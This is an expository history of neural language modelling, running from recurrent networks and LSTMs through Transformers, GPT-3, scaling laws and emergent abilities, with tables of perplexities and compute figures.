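Here x(t) is the vector for word number t, and R is a grid of weights from the hidden units back to themselves. A softmax layer predicts the next word from h(t). The network uses the same H and R at every step, so a longer text needs no extra parameters. After "the dog that chased the cat", the hidden units can still carry information about "dog", because "dog" changed them at the second step and each later state depends on the one before.

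### Why early recurrent networks forgot

To train such a network, a program treats every step as another layer and runs backpropagation from the last step to the first. Each step back multiplies the gradient by the recurrent weights and by the slope of the tanh curve. With a single hidden unit, this is one number per step. If that number stays about the same, the gradient after t steps is the number to the power of t:

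| Steps back | Factor of 0.9 | Factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 13,781 |

If the gradient in a recurrent network is multiplied by 0.9 at each step back through the text, it vanishes. A word 100 steps back then has almost no influence on the update, so the network does not learn to remember it. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient explodes, and a single update can ruin the weights.

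A factor of exactly 1 would avoid both problems, but an ordinary recurrent network cannot hold the factor at 1 and also have a reliable memory. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed this with a single unit connected to itself. The unit had to remember whether a sequence began with a positive or a negative signal, despite continuing random noise. To do this, it needs a recurrent weight above 1, which gives it two stable values, one positive and one negative.

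With a weight of 2, for example, the stable values are about 0.96 and −0.96. If noise pushes the unit slightly away from 0.96, the next step shrinks the deviation to a sixth, which protects the memory. But the gradient measures how much a small early change affects later values, so it also shrinks to a sixth at every step. After ten steps, it is about a sixty-millionth of its original size. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi proved that gradients vanish in any network that stores information in such stable states. They concluded that training became less and less efficient as the gap grew, but was still possible.

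Yoshua Bengio had studied this problem six years before his fixed-context model of 2000. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011), Sutskever, Martens and Hinton wrote that such results and practical difficulties led researchers to nearly abandon recurrent networks.

In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio recommended a simple remedy for exploding gradients called clipping. Whenever the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, clipping scales it down to the threshold without changing its direction. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of (30, 40), whose length is 50, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

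Gradient clipping does not fix vanishing gradients. In one test by Pascanu and colleagues, the network received an A or B at the start of a sequence and another A or B in the middle, and had to output the two letters in order at the end. Training failed on sequences of more than 20 symbols, with or without clipping. When they combined clipping with a penalty on gradients that shrank as they passed back through the sequence, training succeeded on sequences of up to 200 symbols.

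### The LSTM's gated memory

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, changed the hidden unit itself. Their design, the LSTM, contains memory cells. A cell's connection to itself has a fixed weight of exactly 1, with no tanh curve in between:

s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

The cell's content is s, and g is a new value that the network computes from the current word and its own previous outputs. The input gate, i, is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of g enters the cell. The output gate, also between 0 and 1, controls how much of s reaches the rest of the network. Each step back through the cell's content multiplies the gradient by 1, so along this path the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes.

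Without an input gate, the same weights would have to let important words into the cell and keep unimportant ones out. Suppose a cell records whether the subject is plural in "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are". At "keys", the new value is 1 and the input gate is at 0.9, so the cell holds 0.9. The input gate then stays near zero. At "cabinet", which is singular, the new value is −1, but the gate is at 0.05, so the cell's content falls only to 0.85. The output gate then opens, and the cell makes "are" more likely than "is". The network learns through gradient descent when to open and close its gates, just as it learns its other weights.

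The LSTM learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps on artificial tasks. Later versions added a forget gate, which lets the cell clear itself by multiplying its old content by a number between 0 and 1 at each step. If that number stays at 0.99, 37% of the content remains after 100 steps.

The LSTM was available three years before the 2000 model, but the 1997 experiments with it did not involve predicting real text. The recurrent language model that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues presented in 2010 still used Elman's plain design.

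### Mikolov's model for speech recognition

In *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010), Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues called the fixed context a major deficiency of Bengio's approach. They used their own network to re-rank a speech recogniser's candidates, as Schwenk and Gauvain had done. They trained it on up to 6.4 million words from the *New York Times*, less than half the amount of text used to train the AP News network. The hidden layers had between 60 and 400 units. The most complex models took several weeks to train, but the paper does not name the hardware.

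The table compares a five-word Kneser-Ney model with a mixture of that model and the network:

| Training words | Kneser-Ney alone | Mixture with the network | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 336 | 271 | 19% |
| 1 million | 287 | 225 | 22% |
| 6.4 million | 221 | 156 | 29% |

In the experiments of 2000 and 2003, the neural networks had a smaller lead on the larger corpora. Here their lead grew with the amount of text, although the network in the last row also had a larger hidden layer, with 250 units instead of 90. This supports the view that the earlier networks were too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit fully from a large corpus.

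The best combination used three networks that kept learning while they processed the test text, and it lowered the recogniser's word error rate from 13.5% to 11.1%. For recordings of meetings, the competing n-gram model was trained on more than 1.3 billion words. Mikolov and colleagues trained their networks on only 5.4 million words of meetings and telephone calls, because more would have taken too long. Adding three of these networks still cut the word error rate from 24.1% to 22.8%.

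A network with 100 hidden units trained in six hours on the Brown corpus. Mikolov and colleagues compared this with the 113 days in Senécal and Bengio's work, but that figure was for the slow cycling design.

The network's memory was probably short. The program sent the gradient back only one step, so it never directly trained the network to keep a word for later. Adding a cache model, which raises the probability of recent words, still improved the predictions, so Mikolov and colleagues doubted that simple recurrent networks could capture truly long context. Like Bengio and his colleagues in 2000 and 2003, they printed no generated text.

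### Generating text one character at a time

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, did publish samples of text generated by their network. It predicted the next character from an alphabet of 86, so its softmax needed only 86 scores. But it had to learn to spell, and it had to retain information over many more steps than a word-level network to cover the same stretch of text.

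They modified the recurrent design so that each character has its own version of the recurrent weights. After "fix" or "break", for example, the letter "i" suggests that "n" will follow, as in "fixing" and "breaking". Neither the "i" nor the verb alone would be nearly as good a clue. They also replaced ordinary gradient descent with a method that accounts for how quickly the gradient changes. It can take large steps in directions where the gradient is tiny but steady, which helps with vanishing gradients.

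The network had 4.9 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the AP News network. Sutskever and colleagues trained it separately on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and machine learning papers, with about 100 million characters in each corpus. They set aside 10 million characters of each for testing, which left roughly 15 million words for training, about the same as the AP News text. Each run took five days on eight graphics processors. At about 10 FLOP per parameter per character, their training schedule comes to as much as 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 170 times the AP News run.

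On Wikipedia, the network needed 1.60 bits per character, compared with 1.66 for the sequence memoizer, one of the best single models that worked on characters alone. PAQ, a compression program that combines many models, did better than both, with 1.51.

Sutskever and colleagues gave the Wikipedia network the opening "The meaning of life is" and picked the most intriguing result from fewer than ten tries. It continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", then moved on to a show, streets in the 15th century and a "dynamic fairy Dan". Short phrases are mostly grammatical, but the passage as a whole has no topic. The spelling is good, and the network produced plausible new words such as "homosomalist".

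The network also followed some patterns that a table of n-grams would miss. It closed brackets and quotation marks after about 30 characters, which an n-gram model could do only with sequences of 31 characters. Given "England, Spain, France, Germany," it usually continued with more places, though not always countries (one was Massachusetts). Given "(ABC et al", an author name that was not in the corpus, it added a year and often closed the bracket. Without the opening bracket, it put the year in brackets instead. A layperson could have seen that the network had learned something about English, but it would have been hard to find a practical use for its text.

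Training on about ten times as much of Wikipedia improved the score only from 1.60 to 1.55. The network scored almost the same on its training text, 1.54, so it was underfitting, as the 2000 network had been on the larger corpora. Sutskever and colleagues suggested that "brute force alone" might achieve much more with millions of units and billions of connections, but that this would take far more computing power.

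### Why graphics processors suit this arithmetic

Graphics processors were designed to compute the colors of many points on a screen at once. They have many simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers. A layer of a neural network requires similar work, because each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum without waiting for the others in its layer.

Recurrent networks run most efficiently when a program processes many passages in parallel. A recurrent layer with 2,048 units has 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, recurrent weights. If the program processes one passage, it fetches all these weights from memory at every step and uses each one once. The 2003 cluster lost much of its speed this way. If the program processes 128 passages together, it can use each weight 128 times per fetch.

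Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, did this on a single graphics processor sold for computer games. For large networks, their program was 100 times faster than Mikolov's on one core of an ordinary processor. They tested it on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a public collection of about 800 million words, mostly news. The network scores are for mixtures with the five-word model:

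| Model | Parameters | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word Kneser-Ney | 1.74 billion | 30 minutes | 66.9 |
| Network, 128 units | 16 million | 6 hours | 60.8 |
| Network, 512 units | 66 million | 26 hours | 53.2 |
| Network, 2,048 units | 266 million | 4 days | 45.2 |
| Network, 4,096 units | 541 million | 14 days | 42.4 |

Each increase in network size improved the results, and the main drawback was the extra time. On another test, which used transcribed talks, Williams and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the n-gram model's perplexity would never fall below about 73, however much text they added. A network with 8,192 units had already reached 57.5 with one billion words.

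### Google's run of 2016

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google (2016) trained a network with two LSTM layers of 8,192 units each on the same benchmark. It reached a perplexity of 30.0. The previous best single model, which combined a recurrent network with a huge set of n-gram features, had reached 51.3 with 20 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the new network.

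Its hardware and training time look surprisingly similar to those of the AP News run:

| | AP News, 2003 | Google, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Training words | 14 million | 0.8 billion |
| Vocabulary | 17,964 | 793,471 |
| Parameters | 11.9 million | 1.04 billion |
| Hardware | 40 ordinary processors | 32 graphics processors |
| Training time | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Lead over the best n-gram model | 0.10 bits per word | 1.17 bits per word |

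The difference was in the chips. Google used Tesla K40s, which can each perform up to about 4.3 trillion FLOP per second, while each processor in the 2003 cluster averaged 58 million. In three weeks, the 32 chips could have done up to 60,000 times as much arithmetic as the 2003 run, though real programs never run at full speed throughout.

The lead of 1.17 bits is more impressive than it looks, because the 2016 network achieved it alone, while the 2003 score came from mixing a neural network with a trigram model. Chen, Grangier and Auli's fixed-context networks, each trained for a week on one graphics processor, did not beat the n-gram model on this corpus.

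Most of Google's gain came as its networks grew. An LSTM with 512 units had a perplexity of 54.1, and one with 2,048 units had 43.7. With 8,192 units and longer word vectors, perplexity fell to 32.2, and a second layer brought it to 30.6. Computing each word's vector from its spelling gave the final 30.0. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network of similar size was only about 5 points worse than an LSTM, so gates alone cannot explain the progress since 2003.

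Importance sampling, a shortcut Bengio and Senécal introduced in 2003, made the large vocabulary practical. The program drew 8,192 words at each step and used the same words for 2,560 predictions, which cut the arithmetic in the output layer about a hundredfold.

Jozefowicz and colleagues also averaged ten LSTMs with a model based on word sequences, which lowered perplexity to 23.7. They printed six sentences from an ensemble with a perplexity of about 26, selecting by hand only to leave out short and offensive ones. One is "Check back for updates on this breaking news story." Another is about a football match at Stamford Bridge, Chelsea's ground, and correctly mentions three men who played for Chelsea. The sentences still contain mistakes, such as placing Hever Castle, which is in England, "on Long Beach". Most could pass for news at a glance, unlike the Toronto network's prose, but they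 are separate sentences that don't form a paragraph.

### Shuffled sentences

The network could not learn how to write a paragraph, because the sentences in its training corpus were in random order. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* warns that this makes the benchmark useless for testing context that crosses sentence boundaries. The sentence after a question, for example, is almost never the answer. Earlier sentences didn't help with prediction, so the network learned to ignore them.

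Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, measured how much context an LSTM really used. (This is Samy Bengio, a different researcher from Yoshua.) They let the network see only a fixed number of preceding words within the sentence, and compared it with a network much like the 2000 model. These are the perplexities on the Penn Treebank, the corpus of about a million words that Mnih and Teh had also used:

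| Words of context | Kneser-Ney | Network like the 2000 model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 143 | 128 | 106 |
| 8 | 143 | 126 | 93 |
| 12 | not tested | 127 | 90 |

Extra words of context helped the LSTM a lot but the older design hardly at all, so a longer context did little good without a network that could use it, at least on this small corpus. The LSTM was also much better than the older design with only four words of context, so its advantage did not depend on a long memory.

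An LSTM that kept the whole sentence in memory but was reset at each new one had a perplexity of 95, no better than the version with 12 words of context. Carrying its memory across sentences lowered the perplexity to 84, which was possible because the Penn Treebank keeps its sentences in order. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, Chelba and colleagues found that training on segments of only five words gave the same perplexity as the usual 20.

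Other corpora kept their text in order. Jozefowicz and colleagues mention that recurrent networks trained on film subtitles could give basic answers to questions about the colors of objects and facts about people. In subtitles, a question often comes just before its answer, so a network can learn to associate the two.

### One word after another

Even with the right text, recurrent networks were slow to train on long passages. A recurrent network computes its state at each word from its state at the previous word, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in sequence, and backpropagation takes another 1,000 in the opposite direction. Extra processors can handle more passages at the same time, but the steps within each passage still have to run in order.

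Recurrent networks had to process text in order during training, which made short passages attractive. Sutskever and colleagues cut their text into sequences of 250 characters, about 40 words, partly because many short sequences are much easier to spread over several processors than one long one. Google's network carried its memory forward from one segment to the next but sent the gradient back through only 20 words, so it could learn to use information from further back only if that information happened to survive in its memory. The Transformer of 2017 removed the need to process text in order during training.

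## How next-word prediction became visible ability, 2017 to 2020

A recurrent network has to process text in order and fit everything it may need later into its hidden units. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a design for translation that has neither restriction. It keeps a vector for every earlier token, and each new token can draw on any of them through a calculation called attention. In 2020, a Transformer language model answered trivia questions and wrote short news articles that readers could hardly tell from real ones.

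### Attention

A Transformer layer starts with one vector per token. Three grids of learned weights turn each vector into three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "bank" in "the river bank", the program takes the query for "bank" and the key of each token so far, multiplies the two lists number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the result is the average of the values with those weights:

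attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Without the division by √d, long keys would produce such large scores that softmax would put almost all the weight on one token and leave very small gradients.

Suppose the lists have two numbers each, and the query for "bank" is (3, 0). In the values, the first number stands for water and the second for money.

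| Token | Key | Score divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0) | 2.12 | 0.68 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (0.5, 0) | 1.06 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.80, 0.12), which mostly represents water. The layer uses this average to adjust the vector for "bank". In "the savings bank", "savings" might have the same key as "river" but the value (0, 1), and the result would be (0.12, 0.80). The 2000 model had to use one compromise vector for both meanings of "bank".

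The 2000 model also had separate weights for each position. Attention uses the same grids at every position and computes the weights for its average from the words themselves. That average ignores word order, so before the first layer the program adds numbers encoding each token's position to its vector.

Each layer in Vaswani and colleagues' design runs eight such calculations in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own grids, so different heads can pick out different relationships between words. Every token's vector then passes separately through a small network with one hidden layer, similar to the one in the 2000 model.

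### Training on all positions at once

During training, the program has the whole passage, so it can feed in all the tokens together and have the network predict the next token at every position. With "the dog chased the cat", one pass predicts "dog" from "the", "chased" from "the dog", and so on. To keep the network from using the answers, the program sets the scores of all later tokens at each position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

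A passage of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 predictions in one pass. A Transformer needs only one sequential step per layer, rather than one per token as in a recurrent network, because the processors can work on all positions in a layer at the same time.

Distance between tokens also matters less in a Transformer, because the gradient gets from one token to another through a single attention calculation, even if they are 500 tokens apart, so it does not shrink at every step. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that LSTMs predicted as well as Transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind further in.

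Long passages still require a lot of computation because the program compares each token with all earlier ones. That takes about 500,000 comparisons per head for 1,000 tokens and about two million for 2,000. The program also still generates text one token at a time, since each new token depends on the last.

On English-to-German translation, the larger of Vaswani and colleagues' two Transformer models reached a BLEU score of 28.4 after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a combination of several models. The smaller Transformer also beat that result, scoring 27.3 after 12 hours of training.

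### Tokens smaller than words

Bengio and colleagues had replaced rare words with a single symbol because every word in the vocabulary made the output layer larger. Predicting characters avoids this problem but makes the sequence several times longer. Word pieces are a compromise between words and characters.

Byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose the pieces, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbors that occurs most often. In a corpus of the four words "walk", "walked", "talk" and "talked", the pair "a" and "l" occurs four times, so "al" becomes a piece, and then "al" and "k" merge into "alk". Further merges can produce "walk", "talk" and "ed". The program can then represent "stalked", which is not in the corpus, as "s", "talk" and "ed". Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones are split into several.

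Vaswani and colleagues used vocabularies of 32,000 and 37,000 pieces. From GPT-2 on, OpenAI built the vocabularies of its GPT models by merging bytes, the units in which computers store text. All 256 possible bytes are in the vocabulary, so it can represent any word, name or number. "France" and "Paris", which were the same symbol in the AP News text, are now different inputs, and the model receives the actual digits in a sum such as 48 plus 76.

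GPT-3, the largest of the models, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, less than three times the size of the AP News network's. The output layer took 99.7% of the arithmetic in the AP News network but under 0.4% in GPT-3, where scoring every token takes 50,257 × 12,288, or about 618 million, multiply-adds. Researchers had spent a decade trying to avoid this computation, and its share fell mostly because the rest of the network had grown so much.

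Word pieces do hide the spelling of words from the model. GPT-3 almost never managed to reverse the letters of a word.

### GPT and GPT-2

| | AP News network | GPT | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2003 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Parameters | 11.9 million | about 100 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 14 million words | over 7,000 books | 40 gigabytes of web pages | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages |
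| Context | 5 words | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training FLOP | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | not published | 3.1 × 10²³ |

OpenAI trained GPT in two stages. In the first, GPT learned to predict the next token in unpublished books, which have long passages in order, unlike shuffled sentences. In the second, called fine-tuning, OpenAI continued the training on labeled examples of one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) put the compute for the first stage at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 20,000 times as much as the AP News run.

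GPT beat systems designed for a single task on 9 of 12 benchmarks. All of its layers carried over from plain text to the new task, along with whatever they had learned about combining words, whereas only the table of word vectors carried over in Collobert and Weston's work. But fine-tuning normally takes thousands of labeled examples per task, so a person could not get GPT to do a new task just by asking.

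With GPT-2, OpenAI left out the second stage. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) argues that a general system trained on labeled tasks might need hundreds or thousands of different sets of examples, which would be very hard to produce, and that plain text might already contain enough tasks. OpenAI collected web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only those whose links had a score of at least three, as a sign that someone had found them worth reading.

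GPT-2's results on tasks it had not been trained for were uneven. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples. A year later, the best systems trained on the task scored over 35 points higher than GPT-2 had. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, GPT-2 got only 4% right.

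GPT-2 was much stronger as a pure language model. Its perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 35.8 without training on that corpus, while the best LSTM in Chelba and colleagues' tests scored 84 after training on it. GPT-2 could also continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, an ability anyone could see without a benchmark. The earlier recurrent networks had produced at best a plausible sentence.

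### Why ordinary text teaches tasks

OpenAI had tried to filter out all text that was not in English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained. GPT-2 could still translate a little between the two languages. Nobody had given it translation exercises, but web pages contain sentences like this one:

The sign on the door read "Défense de fumer", which is French for "No smoking".

A model that cannot use the French might give "smoking" a probability of 0.01, since many words can follow "No". A model that can translate the phrase might give it 0.9, which lowers its loss on this one word by log₂(90), or about 6.5 bits. Training strengthens whatever raises the probability of the actual next word, and on such pages that includes links between French phrases and their English equivalents. In the same way, knowing the answers helps a model predict quiz pages, and arithmetic helps it predict pages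 of worked sums.

This works only if the task and its solution appear together in the text and both fit in the context. The Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French, but in 2000 Bengio and colleagues used only the French version. Even if the two versions had alternated sentence by sentence, eight words of context would rarely have held enough of the English sentence to translate it.

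The same mechanism suggests how to get a model to do a task. A user writes a prompt, which is text whose most likely continuation is the answer. For example, an English sentence followed by "In French:" is a prompt for a translation.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 and made it over a hundred times larger. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest is the one usually called GPT-3. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the same rate as in the AP News estimate, its training took

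6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

which is about 75 million times the AP News run.

The quality of the training text mattered as well as the quantity. The largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of its text, kept the pages most similar to known good sources, and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. Training went through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

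They tested each model with only an instruction or question in the prompt (zero-shot), with one solved example (one-shot), and with as many examples as worked well, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The parameters did not change during these tests, so anything the model picked up from the examples lasted only while they were in the context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and on adding two numbers below 100.

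| Parameters | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | Addition, zero-shot | Addition, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7 | 51.6 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 15.4 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 100 |

The smallest model had ten times as many parameters as the AP News network, and its training took about 50,000 times as much arithmetic. It also had attention and a context of 2,048 tokens, and was trained on far more text. Yet it could do almost nothing on either test. Even with a context long enough to hold a question, the AP News network would very likely have given wrong answers.

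Trivia scores rise steadily with model size, while addition scores stay close to zero until 6.7 billion parameters and then rise steeply. To check whether GPT-3 had memorized its sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from a harder test. They found only 17, while GPT-3 got 80% of the additions right. Its mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which also suggests calculation rather than recall.

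In another test, the model had to recover a word such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 did this 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Web pages hardly ever contain this puzzle, so the examples probably did more than cue a familiar format. The 13-billion-parameter model reached only 27% with many examples.

Including example translations in the prompt raised GPT-3's BLEU score for French-to-English translation from 21.2 to 39.2, although only 7% of its training text was in languages other than English.

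Brown and colleagues also asked people to judge whether news articles of about 200 words were written by journalists or by the models. With about 80 participants per model, people identified the smallest model's articles correctly 76% of the time and GPT-3's 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The articles read like news but were not reliable, since the model's only information about the events was a headline and subtitle.

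GPT-3 still failed some tests completely. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

### A formula for the error

GPT-3 was too expensive to train by trial and error. Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug in the filtering had left some test questions in the training text, but they could not afford to train the model again. Before training it, they needed good reason to expect that a model of that size would be worth the money.

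Kaplan and colleagues had provided one a few months earlier. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss, L. This is the average of −ln P(correct token), so the perplexity per token is e^L. With enough text and training, the loss depended on the number of parameters, N, in a simple way:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For 150 million parameters this gives a loss of 2.74, or a perplexity of 15.5. For 1.5 billion it gives 2.30 and 10.0. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Similar formulas hold for the number of training tokens, D, and for the computation, C, in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), if the other quantities are not the bottleneck:

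L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The parameter count N excludes the word vectors and the output table. Counted this way, the AP News network would have had only about 30,000 parameters, all in its hidden layer. The formulas are for Transformers, so they cannot predict this network's score.

The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore spend money on a larger model without first perfecting its design.

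By the third formula, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only 11%. But the gains had continued over many orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, and runs that used little computation were enough to estimate the trend. Bengio and colleagues, with a single run on AP News in 2003, had no comparable evidence that a much larger run would be worthwhile.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when doing so requires reading the whole passage. Doubling the size of the largest models had recently improved the score by only 1.5 points, and in 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68% to 76% without examples in its prompt and to 86% with them, and its loss stayed close to the trend set by smaller models.

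Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. With ten times as much computation, they advised making the model about five times larger and using only about twice as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) corrected this advice. It tested over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. To check this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but four times as much text, and it did better than both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

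Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which became a common rule of thumb, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), most of the disagreement between the two scaling laws arose because Kaplan and colleagues left word vectors out of their parameter counts and studied smaller models.

The correction also changed the formula, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, gives as:

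L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their runs. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict exactly what someone will write next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite text. If one of these two terms is large, reducing the other helps little. This fits the experience of the 2000s, when extra text did little for networks that were too small or trained too briefly.

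### From lower error to new abilities

A formula for a model's loss does not predict what the model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3's ability to add numbers looks like an example.

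Loss may be a better measure than size, though. Du and colleagues compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that models with the same loss had about the same test results. A small model trained for longer could match a larger one trained for less time. The models began to improve on exam questions and mathematical problems when their loss fell below about 2.2, a threshold specific to the mixture of text and the tokens used in the study.

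Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that such jumps can come from the way researchers score answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the idea with a score of the form xⁿ. Suppose an answer has five digits, the model gets each one right with probability x, and only a completely correct answer counts, so the score is x⁵. As x rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Smooth improvement in the skill then looks like a sudden jump on the graph. Brown and colleagues also required exact answers in their addition test, so part of the steep rise there could have this cause.

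Du and colleagues tested the objection by measuring the probability their models gave to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, which can rise gradually. That probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. So the choice of score can exaggerate a jump, but it does not explain every jump.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied small Transformers with 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at a different time in each run and earlier on average in larger models. In some of the smallest models,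 it never came.

At the jump, several attention heads had learned useful patterns, such as attending to the previous token or copying a token from an earlier repetition. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention weights of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that learning which tokens to attend to was the obstacle, at least for simple tasks like this one. A smooth loss curve could then be the sum of many jumps, each on a different skill and too small to show up in the average. In their experiments with artificial data, where they could track each part of the task separately, the drops in the overall loss did come from learning one part at a time.

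How well loss predicts ability seems to depend on what researchers hold constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and designs as long as the training text is the same, but it also cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained using several methods for stretching a limited amount of text, all fell on a single curve of loss against test results. For tests on which small models scored near zero, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which improved long before the model could produce that answer.

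In other studies, loss was a less reliable guide to ability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with similar losses could differ on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and that the model with the lower loss sometimes did worse. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used training loss to predict whether a model would succeed on reasoning problems. The predictions scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This may be because training loss is a single number for the whole model and doesn't distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

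A model with a lower loss on the same kind of text is usually more able, but it is much harder to predict when a particular ability will appear. Complete failure by the early networks at arithmetic or question answering would therefore have been weak evidence about whether the method could eventually succeed. Perplexity was the better guide, but in 2003 nobody knew how far it had to fall before a layperson would notice a difference.

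At the end of 2026, models first trained on next-word prediction write software, solve research problems in mathematics and carry out long tasks on computers. Later training on instructions and human preferences helps them do this. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), such training can substantially change a model's performance without any additional pretraining.

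## Old designs retrained on modern hardware

Computers, corpora and training methods all improved between 2003 and 2020, so the history alone does not clearly show how much each contributed. Training an old design on new hardware can help separate them. Sun and Iyyer did this with the 2000 model in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2021), first leaving it nearly unchanged and then adding newer methods.

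### The 2000 model with more layers

Sun and Iyyer trained their models on WikiText-103, a corpus of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, using four gaming graphics cards. Their vocabulary of 267,000 words was about 15 times as large as the AP News network's. A larger vocabulary makes prediction harder, so the perplexities below cannot be compared with those of 2003. The last column shows how many bits per word each model saves over the one above it.

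| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, small as in 2003 | 32 million | 216 | – |
| Old design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 | 0.75 |
| Modernized, 1 layer | 123 million | 52.8 | 1.28 |
| Modernized, 4 layers | 128 million | 38.3 | 0.46 |
| Modernized, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 | 0.27 |
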